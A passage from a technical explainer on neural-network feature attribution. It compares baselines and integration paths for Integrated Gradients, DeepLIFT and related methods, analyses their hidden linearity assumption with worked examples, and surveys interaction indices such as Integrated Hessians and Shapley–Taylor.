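In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found the same effect in Inception V4, a large image classifier. In a photograph of a killer whale, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did not highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour hides that colour instead. They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of zero gets a score of zero, although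 that level would be fatal.

This behaviour is partly intended, since an absent feature should get no credit, but zero does not always mean absent. It does in images of handwritten digits, where zero is the background, and Shrikumar and colleagues used a baseline of zero for them.

### Common baselines

For photographs, Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a single colour:

- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail but keeps the broad areas of colour. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so the scores favour edges and fine texture.
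- Random noise has no fixed colour to hide, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance and score close to zero.
- The "maximum distance" image sets each pixel to whichever extreme is farther from its actual value. No pixel then has a difference of zero, but the image contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing information.

Language models represent each word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an embedding. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which all these numbers are zero. No real sentence has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

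DNA models usually receive four numbers per position, a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the other three. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results from two kinds of baseline. One uses the background frequency of each letter at every position, even though no real sequence has those values. The other uses shuffled copies of the sequence. In any one copy, about a quarter of the positions keep their letter by chance and score zero, which is a reason to average over several copies.

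A dataset's average can also be an odd baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model that has three variables and a state that circles around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables got little credit near the centre, where the state is close to the mean. The paper warns that a system may never reach its mean state.

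Sundararajan and colleagues also recommended a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) found that a black image does not meet this condition for object detectors, whose outputs include the coordinates of boxes. It proposes dropping the condition and reading the scores as explaining the difference between input and baseline. Users can then choose a baseline for the contrast they care about. *GANMEX*, for example, uses an image generator to explain why a network chose one class over another.

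### Averaging over many baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid relying on one baseline by drawing many from the training data. They call the method expected gradients:

EG_i = E[(x_i − x̄_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x̄ + t(x − x̄))]

E is the average over random choices of x̄ from the dataset and t between 0 and 1. For each sample, the program picks a training example and a point on the line from that example to the input, then computes one gradient at that point. Averaging the samples estimates the average Integrated Gradients scores over all the baselines, without computing a separate integral for each.

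The scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baselines, so they explain why this output differs from a typical one. In the spot detector, averaging over a black and a white baseline gives each pixel 0.5. In the medical example, most other patients have higher blood sugar, so a level of 0 can now get a nonzero score.

Expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark measures with synthetic data, but the margins were small (3.731 against 3.667 on one measure). Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples to reach completeness. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. The user must also choose which distribution to draw baselines from.

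DeepSHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. It runs DeepLIFT against K baselines and averages the scores:

φ_i = (1/K) Σ_k m_i^(k) (x_i − x̄_i^(k))

where m_i^(k) is the multiplier of feature i for baseline k. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extended it to pipelines that combine neural networks with other models, such as decision trees.

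The goal is to estimate the Shapley values of the input features. Averaging these values over a set of baselines gives marginal Shapley values, in which missing features take their values from a randomly drawn example.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows that the Rescale rule is approximate because it computes an exact Shapley value for the nonlinearity but then divides it among the inputs as if the neuron were linear. This is why, in the earlier example of a minimum, the rule credited only the smaller input even though the exact Shapley values are equal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore describes the estimates from both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased. Using more baselines reduces the random error in DeepSHAP but does not remove this bias.

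### Changing the path

The choice of path can even change the sign of a score. In the two-input network from earlier, with (1, 2) as the baseline and (2, 1) as the input, three paths give these scores:

| Path | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | −8.5 |
| x_1 changes first, then x_2 | −2 | −6 |
| x_2 changes first, then x_1 | 3 | −11 |

Each row adds up to −8, the change in output. The last two rows give the scores for the two orders that the Shapley value averages over. Here their average happens to equal the straight-line scores.

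Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, changed the path to reduce noise in image maps. In their example, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the straight line from a black image to the photograph, yet the gradients there stayed large. The effects of different pixels cancelled in the total, but irrelevant pixels could still build up sizeable scores of their own. Guided Integrated Gradients therefore chooses its path as it goes:

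1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest derivatives, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values.
4. Repeat until the image matches the input.

In the two-input network, the gradient at the baseline is (−2, 11), so x_1 moves first and the method gives the second row of the table. Completeness still holds. But because the path now depends on the model, the method can violate the linearity axiom, which requires the scores for the average of two models to be the average of their scores. A program also has to compute the steps one after another, because each depends on the last.

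The Guided Integrated Gradients paper tests how well attributions pick out the pixels that human annotators marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an Inception network on ImageNet, Guided Integrated Gradients scored 0.712 and Integrated Gradients 0.655. An edge detector, which uses no network, scored 0.610. On photographs of retinas, Guided Integrated Gradients scored 0.619, against 0.833 for Integrated Gradients. Forcing the guided path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863. These tests measure whether attributions fall on the pixels that annotators marked, which may not be the ones the network relied on.

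Other methods use different paths. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, follow the shortest path under a distance derived from the model's Jacobian. They acknowledge that finding such paths efficiently is still a problem.

### Path points unlike the training data

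The straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through very dark copies of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey point out that the training data do not constrain the network's gradients on such images. The scores may therefore partly reflect how the network happens to behave on images it never had to classify during training. Changing pixels separately, as Guided Integrated Gradients does, can produce even stranger images.

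Drawing baselines from the training data still produces unrealistic images along the path, because the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. DeepLIFT needs no intermediate images, but a black or noisy baseline may be unlike anything in the training data. Some methods use a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to keep the whole path close to real photographs.

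### UNI: a baseline computed from the model

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, argue that every fixed baseline adds an assumption that is not part of the network. When they changed the brightness or saturation of photographs, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline missed dark features such as a boat's hull. A blurred baseline failed on blurred photographs, and a noisy baseline gave erratic scores on noisy ones.

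Their method, UNI, computes a separate baseline for each combination of image and network:

1. Copy the network and take one training step in reverse, which increases the copy's error on this image. The copy has now partly "unlearned" the image.
2. Adjust the image in ten small steps so that the original network's class probabilities for the adjusted image approach the copy's probabilities for the unadjusted one. The total adjustment has a Euclidean length of at most 0.25.
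3. Use the adjusted image as the baseline and run Integrated Gradients along a straight line with 15 steps.

Choi and colleagues tested UNI on six ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers. The table gives the range of average results over the six:

| Measure | UNI | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| How steadily confidence rises along the path | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.88 |
| Insertion | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
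| Correlation between scores and the effect of removing pixels | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The first measure is a rank correlation, and a high value is unsurprising for a short path that starts where the network is less confident. The insertion test adds pixels to a featureless image, highest-scoring first, and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. UNI had the best insertion result on all six networks, ahead of Integrated Gradients and five other methods.

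The last row compares the total score of random sets of pixels, each a quarter of the image, with the change in confidence when those pixels are removed. The correlations are weak for every method. The researchers also ignored the signs of the correlations, so scores that pointed in the wrong direction could count as a success.

UNI's scores were harder to manipulate than those of Integrated Gradients when images were altered slightly to change the scores as much as possible without changing the predicted class. On a vision transformer, the rank correlation between the scores before and after the alteration was 0.319 for UNI and 0.018 for Integrated Gradients. In a preliminary test on three small language models, using UNI's baseline instead of a random one roughly halved the error of a gradient-based estimate of the effect of replacing internal activations.

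The UNI baseline looks almost identical to the original photograph, yet it lowers the network's confidence by 70% to 95%. People make adversarial examples with the same kind of small, targeted changes. Comparing the photograph with this baseline suits questions about small changes to the photograph, for which a distant baseline can provably mislead. It does not show how the network's output would change if the object were missing, which is what a black or blurred baseline is meant to show.

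*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also defines the baseline through the network's predictions. It changes the image step by step towards one for which the network gives every class the same probability. On six ImageNet networks, the method clearly improved one measure of attribution quality but was only competitive on the others.

### Comparing baselines and paths

Experiments cannot easily settle which baseline is best, because a test that removes pixels has to replace them with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the replacement changes which methods score best, even for a linear model. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all get the best possible result when the test replaces pixels with zeros, but other methods do when it uses random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues, who did not name a best baseline, likewise found that a blurred baseline did especially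 well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

The method in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) breaks the difference between photograph and baseline into components and adds the largest ones first, so that broad shapes appear before fine detail. Kim, Lee and colleagues compared ten methods on three image datasets and three networks. They scored each method by its insertion result minus its result on the opposite test, deletion, so higher is better. Their method came first in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network.

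Two methods that use a generative model to keep the path realistic did no better than plain Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, they scored 0.150 and 0.160, against 0.159 for Integrated Gradients. Either unrealistic path points do little harm by this measure, or the generative models did not make the paths realistic enough to help.

Most methods in that comparison started from a black image. In a smaller test on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues varied the baseline:

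| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral path more than doubles the straight line's result with a black baseline, but the two are almost equal with a blurred one. Much of the benefit of a better path in this test therefore comes from compensating for a poor baseline, and a user could get most of it by keeping the straight line and using a blurred image as the baseline.

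The spectral path did not work as well on text. With the setting used for images, it scored below plain Integrated Gradients in three of four tests on language models that classify reviews. Kim and colleagues say this is because the largest components of a set of word embeddings do not generally correspond to the broad meaning of the text.

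## The linear assumption that remains

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients still return one number per feature, whichever baseline and path the user chooses. This list of numbers leaves nothing out for a linear model but simplifies a nonlinear network. The two methods make this simplification at different points in the calculation.

The gradient at the input x defines a tangent plane that reliably approximates the model's output only for small steps from x. Gradient × input uses this plane all the way to the baseline, so it assumes the slopes at x stay the same over the whole distance.

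DeepLIFT replaces each neuron's curve with a secant line through the neuron's values on the baseline and on the input. A chain of straight lines and weighted sums is itself linear, so for any input u the network becomes

F(u) ≈ F(x̄) + M(u − x̄)

This is exact at u = x̄ and u = x, but not necessarily at a third input. Shrikumar and colleagues write that when a neuron's nonlinearity is well-behaved, its output is "locally linear in its inputs", and offer this as an extra reason to make contributions add up to the total change. Completeness doesn't require local linearity, but using M to predict the output at a third input does.

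Integrated Gradients uses gradients from the whole path, so it accounts for any curvature there. But it keeps only the average gradient and discards how the gradient changed along the path.

The simplest way to check a list of scores is to remove several features by setting them to their baseline values. If the scores work like the terms of a linear model, the output should fall by the sum of the removed features' scores.

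### Two features that need each other

For F = x_1·x_2, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). The gradient at the input is (1, 1), so gradient × input gives each feature a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The gradient at each point (t, t) on that path is (t, t), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Each feature scores 0.5, and the scores add up to 1, which matches the change in output.

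DeepLIFT has no standard rule for a multiplication, but a network can build one out of squares:

x_1·x_2 = ½[(x_1 + x_2)² − x_1² − x_2²]

The secant slopes of the three squares between the baseline and the input are 2, 1 and 1, so M is (0.5, 0.5). DeepLIFT then gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients. M correctly predicts an output of 1 at (1, 1), but it predicts 0.5 at (1, 0), where the output is 0.

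Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, twice what its score of 0.5 implies. Removing both also lowers it by 1. No pair of scores can match all three removals, because each score would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1. Gradient × input matches the two single removals here but not the joint one, and Integrated Gradients matches only the joint one.

Very different functions can also receive the same scores. The capped sum from earlier and a plain average both get 0.5 for each feature from Integrated Gradients:

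| Function | Output at (0, 0) | At (1, 0) or (0, 1) | At (1, 1) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1·x_2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (x_1 + x_2)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x_1 + x_2, capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

From the scores alone, a reader can't tell whether the output needs both features, needs only one of them, or gets half from each.

The missing information is the interaction, which for two features is

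I = F(both) − F(only x_1) − F(only x_2) + F(neither)

The interaction I is 1 for the product, 0 for the average and −1 for the capped sum. If two scores add up to the total change, their errors in predicting the two single removals add up to I, so at least one error must be |I|/2 or larger in magnitude, whatever method produced the scores.

### The error for a quadratic function

For a quadratic function with any number of features, the error of Integrated Gradients has an exact formula. Let Δ = x − x̄ be the step from baseline to input, and let g be the gradient at the baseline. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. Then for any step u from the baseline,

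F(x̄ + u) = F(x̄) + Σ_i g_i u_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij u_i u_j

After a fraction t of the straight line, the slope for feature i is g_i + t Σ_j H_ij Δ_j. The average of t between 0 and 1 is ½, so multiplying the average slope by Δ_i gives

IG_i = g_i Δ_i + ½ H_ii Δ_i² + ½ Δ_i Σ_(j≠i) H_ij Δ_j

Now remove feature i by setting u_i to 0 and leaving the other features at Δ. Every term without feature i stays the same and cancels. Each pair of features appears twice in the double sum, once as H_ij and once as H_ji, so the factor of ½ disappears for pairs:

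Fall in output = g_i Δ_i + ½ H_ii Δ_i² + Δ_i Σ_(j≠i) H_ij Δ_j

Subtracting the score from the fall leaves

Error = ½ Δ_i Σ_(j≠i) H_ij Δ_j

The score therefore misses exactly half of the feature's interactions. In the product example, H_12 and both steps are 1, so the error is 0.5.

H_ii does not appear in the error, so a feature's curvature adds no error if it involves no other feature. Gradient × input has the opposite weakness. It multiplies the slopes at x by Δ, and its error for a single removal has size ½ H_ii Δ_i², which doesn't involve the other features.

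The same subtraction works for removing a group of features S:

Error = ½ Σ_(i in S) Σ_(j not in S) H_ij Δ_i Δ_j

When a group of features is removed, only interactions between those features and the remaining ones affect the reliability of the group's total score. The total for a whole object in a photograph, or a whole motif in DNA, can therefore be more reliable than the scores of its separate pixels or letters, provided that most of the interactions are within the group.

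Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extend this kind of analysis beyond quadratics. They expand the network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline. Terms that contain a single feature are its independent effect, and terms that contain several features are interactions. They then show how each method divides these terms. Their example is a model that recognises a study room:

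F = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is not. With all three objects present, the output is 5.

| Object | Fall in output when removed | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 5 | 3.67 |
| Desk | 2 | 0.67 |
| Lamp | 2 | 0.67 |
| Sum | 9 | 5 |

Ablation attributes the whole interaction to each of its three features, and so counts it three times, while Integrated Gradients attributes a third to each. In a product of m features, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/m of the product, even though removing any one of them removes the whole product. The error is therefore smallest in the quadratic formula, where each feature gets half, and grows as more features interact.

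Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing effects fairly among features. A feature should receive all of its independent effect, an interaction effect should go only to the features involved, and those features should together receive all of it. They conclude that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the Shapley value satisfy all three. Attributions that meet these principles can still poorly predict the effect of removing features, as in the desk and lamp example.

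The Taylor analysis gives Rescale the same formula as Integrated Gradients. This agrees with the earlier result for networks with one hidden layer, but it can't hold for all deeper networks, because Rescale can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. The Taylor series also requires derivatives that ReLU networks lack, so the analysis applies only to smooth approximations of them.

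### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues defined a formal test based on removing features, called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the group's scores add up to the drop in output when all n are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness. Ablating one feature at a time satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

Their Proposition 4 states that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT with Rescale, and ablation satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task in question. The reason they give is that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear interactions.

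In one direction of the proof, the model is linear, so every method gives each feature its weight times its value, and the products for any set of features add up to the effect of removing that set. The argument for the other direction is that a nonlinear model must contain two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals, so the scores must fail either Sensitivity-1 or Sensitivity-2.

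That last argument has a gap, because a model can be nonlinear without any interactions. Take F = x_1² + x_2² at the input (3, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0):

| | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when removed | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Gradient × input | 18 | 8 | 26 |

Integrated Gradients passes for every n even though the function is curved everywhere. Gradient × input fails, so refuting a statement about all five methods together takes a different example. F = ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2) works if the inputs can be positive or negative. This function is not linear, yet at (3, −2) all five methods give scores of 3 and 0, which match the effect of every removal. The same happens at any other input.

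What Sensitivity-n really requires is that features do not interact. Suppose a method's scores predict every removal correctly at every input. Removing everything except feature i must then leave an output of F(x̄) + a_i. That output depends only on x_i, so a_i does too, and F is a sum of separate functions:

F(x) = F(x̄) + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + …

where each h_i is zero at the baseline. Conversely, for any function of this form, Integrated Gradients gives feature i exactly h_i(x_i), which is also the fall in output when someone removes it. For Integrated Gradients, then, passing for every n at every input is equivalent to the function being additive.

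Additivity is still a kind of linearity. If s_i is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is at its baseline value, the output is F(x̄) + Σ_i s_i a_i, which is linear in these on-off switches but need not be linear in the features' values. In the example, dividing the score of 9 by the distance of 3 gives a slope of 3, so lowering x_1 from 3 to 2 should lower the output by 3, but it falls by 5. Predicting the effect of complete removals requires only that features don't interact. Predicting partial changes from a fixed weight also requires the output to be linear in the feature's value.

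### The correlation experiments

Real networks do have interactions, so Ancona and colleagues measured how far the methods were from passing. For many values of n, up to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random groups of n features from each input. They calculated the correlation between a group's total score and the fall in output when they removed the group, then averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs from each dataset.

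They published these experiments in 2018, and most of the networks were small even then. They tested a convolutional and a fully connected network on handwritten digits, each in four versions with different nonlinearities. They also used a small image classifier with 80.5% test accuracy, the much larger Inception v3, and two networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

Ablation had the highest correlation for small groups, as its definition suggests, but the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. A possible explanation, based on the quadratic formula, is that adding up ablation scores counts every interaction inside the group twice, and the number of pairs in a group of n features grows as n(n − 1)/2. For larger groups, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP.

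A handwritten zero shows the difference between small and large groups of pixels. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and ablation did not. When the researchers removed pixels in order of score, ablation's choices lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the choices made by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. Changing one empty pixel may have little effect while its neighbours are still empty, even if the whole area matters a great deal.

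On one shallow film-review network with 87.3% accuracy, all the methods agreed and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. That network was close to additive, so each word's contribution depended little on the other words. But on Inception v3, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of a contribution wrong.

A high correlation is weaker evidence than passing the test, because doubling all the scores would make every prediction wrong without changing the correlation. Gradient × input can achieve a high correlation even when the sum of its scores is far off.

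### Attribution as a fitted linear model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, connect attribution to linearity more directly. They define explanation as local function approximation, which means fitting a simple model to a complicated one near a chosen input. The user chooses a class of simple models, a distribution of altered inputs called the neighbourhood, and a loss that measures disagreement between the two models. The explanation is the simple model with the lowest average loss over the neighbourhood.

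They show that eight popular methods fit this description, all with a linear model:

| Neighbourhood | Loss | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| Input plus random noise | Difference in gradients | SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies |
| The same, with noise shrinking to zero | Difference in gradients | Gradient |
| Input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Difference in gradients | Integrated Gradients |
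| The same, with the factor close to 1 | Difference in gradients | Gradient × input |
| Input with random features set to zero | Difference in outputs | LIME, KernelSHAP or ablation, depending on how the features are drawn |
| Input plus random noise | Difference in outputs | C-LIME |

For Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, the proof takes two lines. Let ξ be the random factor, so the altered input is ξx. The fit looks for one vector w that stays as close as possible to x multiplied by the gradient at ξx:

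minimise E‖x ⊙ ∇F(ξx) − w‖²

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and E is the average over ξ. The vector closest to a varying quantity, in squared distance, is its average. So w = x ⊙ E[∇F(ξx)], which is the formula for Integrated Gradients. The scores are the weights of the linear model that best matches the network's gradients along the line.

The loss that remains after the fit measures how much the gradients varied, but Integrated Gradients does not report it. It would be a poor warning about interactions, because it can be larger for a function that has none. At (1, 1), the loss is 1/6 for x_1·x_2 and 2/3 for x_1² + x_2², although the scores mispredict the effect of removing a single input only for the product.

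Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the distance between the network and the class of simple models, meaning the largest error of the best simple model over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation's error is largest and build a neighbourhood along the line from the original input to that one. Every simple model has an error of at least d somewhere, so the explanation's error at that input is at least d.

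For x_1·x_2 on the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), with error measured as the absolute difference in output, d is 1/4. The best linear function is (x_1 + x_2)/2 − 1/4, which is wrong by 1/4 at each of the four corners. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both give the linear function (x_1 + x_2)/2, which is exact at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but wrong by 1/2 at the other two corners.

The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists. That neighbourhood may lie far from any realistic input, so the theorem does not show that an explanation fails in a case that matters. But it does mean that we can't identify the best explanation of a nonlinear network without specifying which changes the explanation should predict.

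Han and colleagues showed the effect in an experiment on tabular data. They trained networks to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and whether borrowers would keep up their payments from 24 facts about their credit. For 100 test cases, they changed the features that each method ranked as least important and recorded how much the prediction moved. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, ablation, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. This matches the two investment questions from earlier, since adding noise tests the effect of small changes and zeroing tests contributions.

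Han and colleagues also propose that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. On continuous data, the gradient passes this check, but Integrated Gradients returns the weights multiplied by the input. They recommend dropping the multiplication. This makes sense for someone who wants to know how the model responds to changes, but the multiplied numbers are the right answer to where the $115,000 came from.

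In an appendix, Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT from the eight methods because it violates implementation invariance. A fit depends only on the function the network computes, so no choice of neighbourhood and loss for the whole network could reproduce the different scores DeepLIFT gives to the equivalent networks f and g from earlier.

DeepLIFT is just as linear despite the exclusion. A secant slope is the average derivative between a neuron's two pre-activations, so it solves the same fitting problem for a function of one variable. DeepLIFT fits a line to each neuron separately and multiplies the slopes, whereas Integrated Gradients fits one linear model to the whole network.

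Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring training examples or internal components also rely on the same few techniques, including linear approximation.

### Whether the path integral assumes linearity

A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that the method does not assume linearity. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that it requires only a function that is differentiable along the path. For x_1·x_2, the scores of 0.5 describe that path exactly, because each feature's movement produces half of the rise as both increase together. Such scores are enough for people sharing a cost, because the bill is fixed, nobody leaves the project, and the shares only have to add up to the total.

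DeepLIFT has a similar defence, since M reproduces the change from baseline to input exactly, however curved the neurons are.

But people often use the scores to draw conclusions about inputs other than the two for which the scores have to add up. They rank features, erase the highest-scoring ones and expect the output to fall, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' test on digits, or they treat a score of zero as a sign that a feature doesn't matter. Han and colleagues go further and describe a good explanation as a simplification accurate enough to predict the outcomes of a set of perturbations.

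The defence is correct about how software computes the scores. But anyone who uses the scores as separate weights to predict what the network would do without a feature assumes linearity, or at least additivity. A user who only wants to divide the total among the features does not need this assumption.

### Reporting interactions

The most direct remedy is to report interactions alongside the scores for single features. Janizek and colleagues do this with Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to its own output. The score of feature i is itself a function of all the inputs, so the method can ask how much feature j contributed to that score. For two different features, the result is

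Γ_ij = Δ_i Δ_j ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j (x̄ + αβΔ) dα dβ

Each feature also has a term Γ_ii, which is its ordinary score minus all its interactions. All the terms, including the interactions, add up to the change in output.

The method helps where ordinary scores hide everything. Consider a function that is 1 when exactly one of two features is on:

F = x_1 + x_2 − 2·x_1·x_2

With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0 at (1, 1), the same as at (0, 0). Either feature alone would raise the output, but together they cancel out. Integrated Hessians gives each feature 0.5 and the interaction a total of −1. Janizek and colleagues show the same pattern in a neural network trained on this function.

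*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), treats features as either present or absent. The user chooses the largest size of group to report. If that size is 2, a single feature's value is the change in output from adding it to the baseline alone. For a pair, the method draws a random order of all the features and takes the set T of those that come before both members of the pair. It then computes

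F(T with both) − F(T with i) − F(T with j) + F(T)

and averages over all orders. The values for single features and pairs add up to the total change in output.

The two methods divide the same functions differently at (1, 1):

| Function | Method | Each feature | Interaction, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1·x_2 | Integrated Hessians | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x_1·x_2 | Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1 |
| x_1 + x_2 − 2·x_1·x_2 | Integrated Hessians | 0.5 | −1 |
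| x_1 + x_2 − 2·x_1·x_2 | Shapley–Taylor | 1 | −2 |

Neither feature in the product has any effect on its own, but Integrated Hessians assigns half of the output to single features. The Shapley–Taylor values match what happens when features are added to the baseline. They also predict the effect of every removal exactly if no interaction involves more than two features.

Pairwise scores have the same problem when more than two features interact. In the study-room model, the book gets 3 and each of the three pairs gets 0.67, although no pair of objects has any joint effect without the third. Reporting scores for larger groups solves this but makes the explanation longer.

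As with single scores, the choice between interaction indices depends on which axioms a user accepts. For example, *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that scores from the older Shapley interaction index do not generally add up to the change in output once the index covers pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that this can exaggerate interactions or give them what seems to be the wrong sign.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. A colour image with 150,528 inputs has about 11 billion pairs of inputs. Exact Shapley–Taylor values require the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orders, or first choosing a few features with high Integrated Gradients scores or Shapley values. But selecting by score can discard a pair with a strong interaction, as in the last function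 above, where both features score 0 by either method at (1, 1).

Integrated Hessians can compute second derivatives in parallel on a graphics processor. Janizek and colleagues timed it on 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. It was slower than other methods when there were few features, but it scaled better as the number of features grew. For 500 features, they estimated that even a rough sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours.

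ReLU networks need an extra step, because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth curve:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β keeps the curve close to ReLU but concentrates the bend in a narrow range, so the integral needs more sample points. For a network with a single softplus unit, a proven bound on the number of points grows with β².

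They also compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A small transformer classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as one between "movie" and "bad". The interactions suggest that only the transformer had learned how negation works here, though this is a single sentence chosen as an illustration.

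*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes combinations of a network's blocks instead of its input features. Each block in a transformer language model adds its output to a running total. If every block were linear, a model with L blocks would be exactly the sum of 2^L paths, one for every subset of blocks. Real blocks are nonlinear, so the method replaces them with jets, which are Taylor series cut off at a chosen order. This gives polynomial paths from input to output, plus a remainder that contains everything the paths leave out.

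The remainder shows the error of the approximation, which a list of attributions does not. It does not necessarily shrink as the order rises, because the user chooses the expansion points. Chen and colleagues therefore present the method as rewriting the calculation rather than approximating it. In their tests on GPT models, the outputs of some simple expansions had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the real outputs, although this measure ignores differences in scale.

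A full expansion is infeasible for a large model. A model with 32 blocks has more than 4 billion paths, and the computation needed for each step grows with the number of points and the order of the series. Users have to pick a few paths to examine and leave the rest in the remainder.

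## How close to linear networks are around a real input

The gradient reliably predicts the effect of small enough changes to an input, but how small they must be depends on the network. Researchers first studied this by counting the linear regions of ReLU networks. More recently, they have measured the error of the gradient's predictions directly.

### The size of a linear region

The hidden units of a ReLU network divide the input space into linear regions, each with its own Jacobian. Each first-layer unit cuts the input space in two along the hyperplane where its pre-activation is zero, and units in later layers cut the pieces again. The region around an input is the set of points that satisfy one inequality per hidden unit. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) studies digit classifiers with 3,072 hidden units, so 3,072 inequalities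 and the limits on pixel values define each region.

When an input crosses one boundary, one unit switches on or off, and the Jacobian changes only by that unit's contribution. In the two-input network from earlier, the Jacobian is (3, 6) at (2, 1) and (−2, 11) at (1, 2). The difference, (−5, 5), is the second unit's output weight, 5, times its input weights, (−1, 1).

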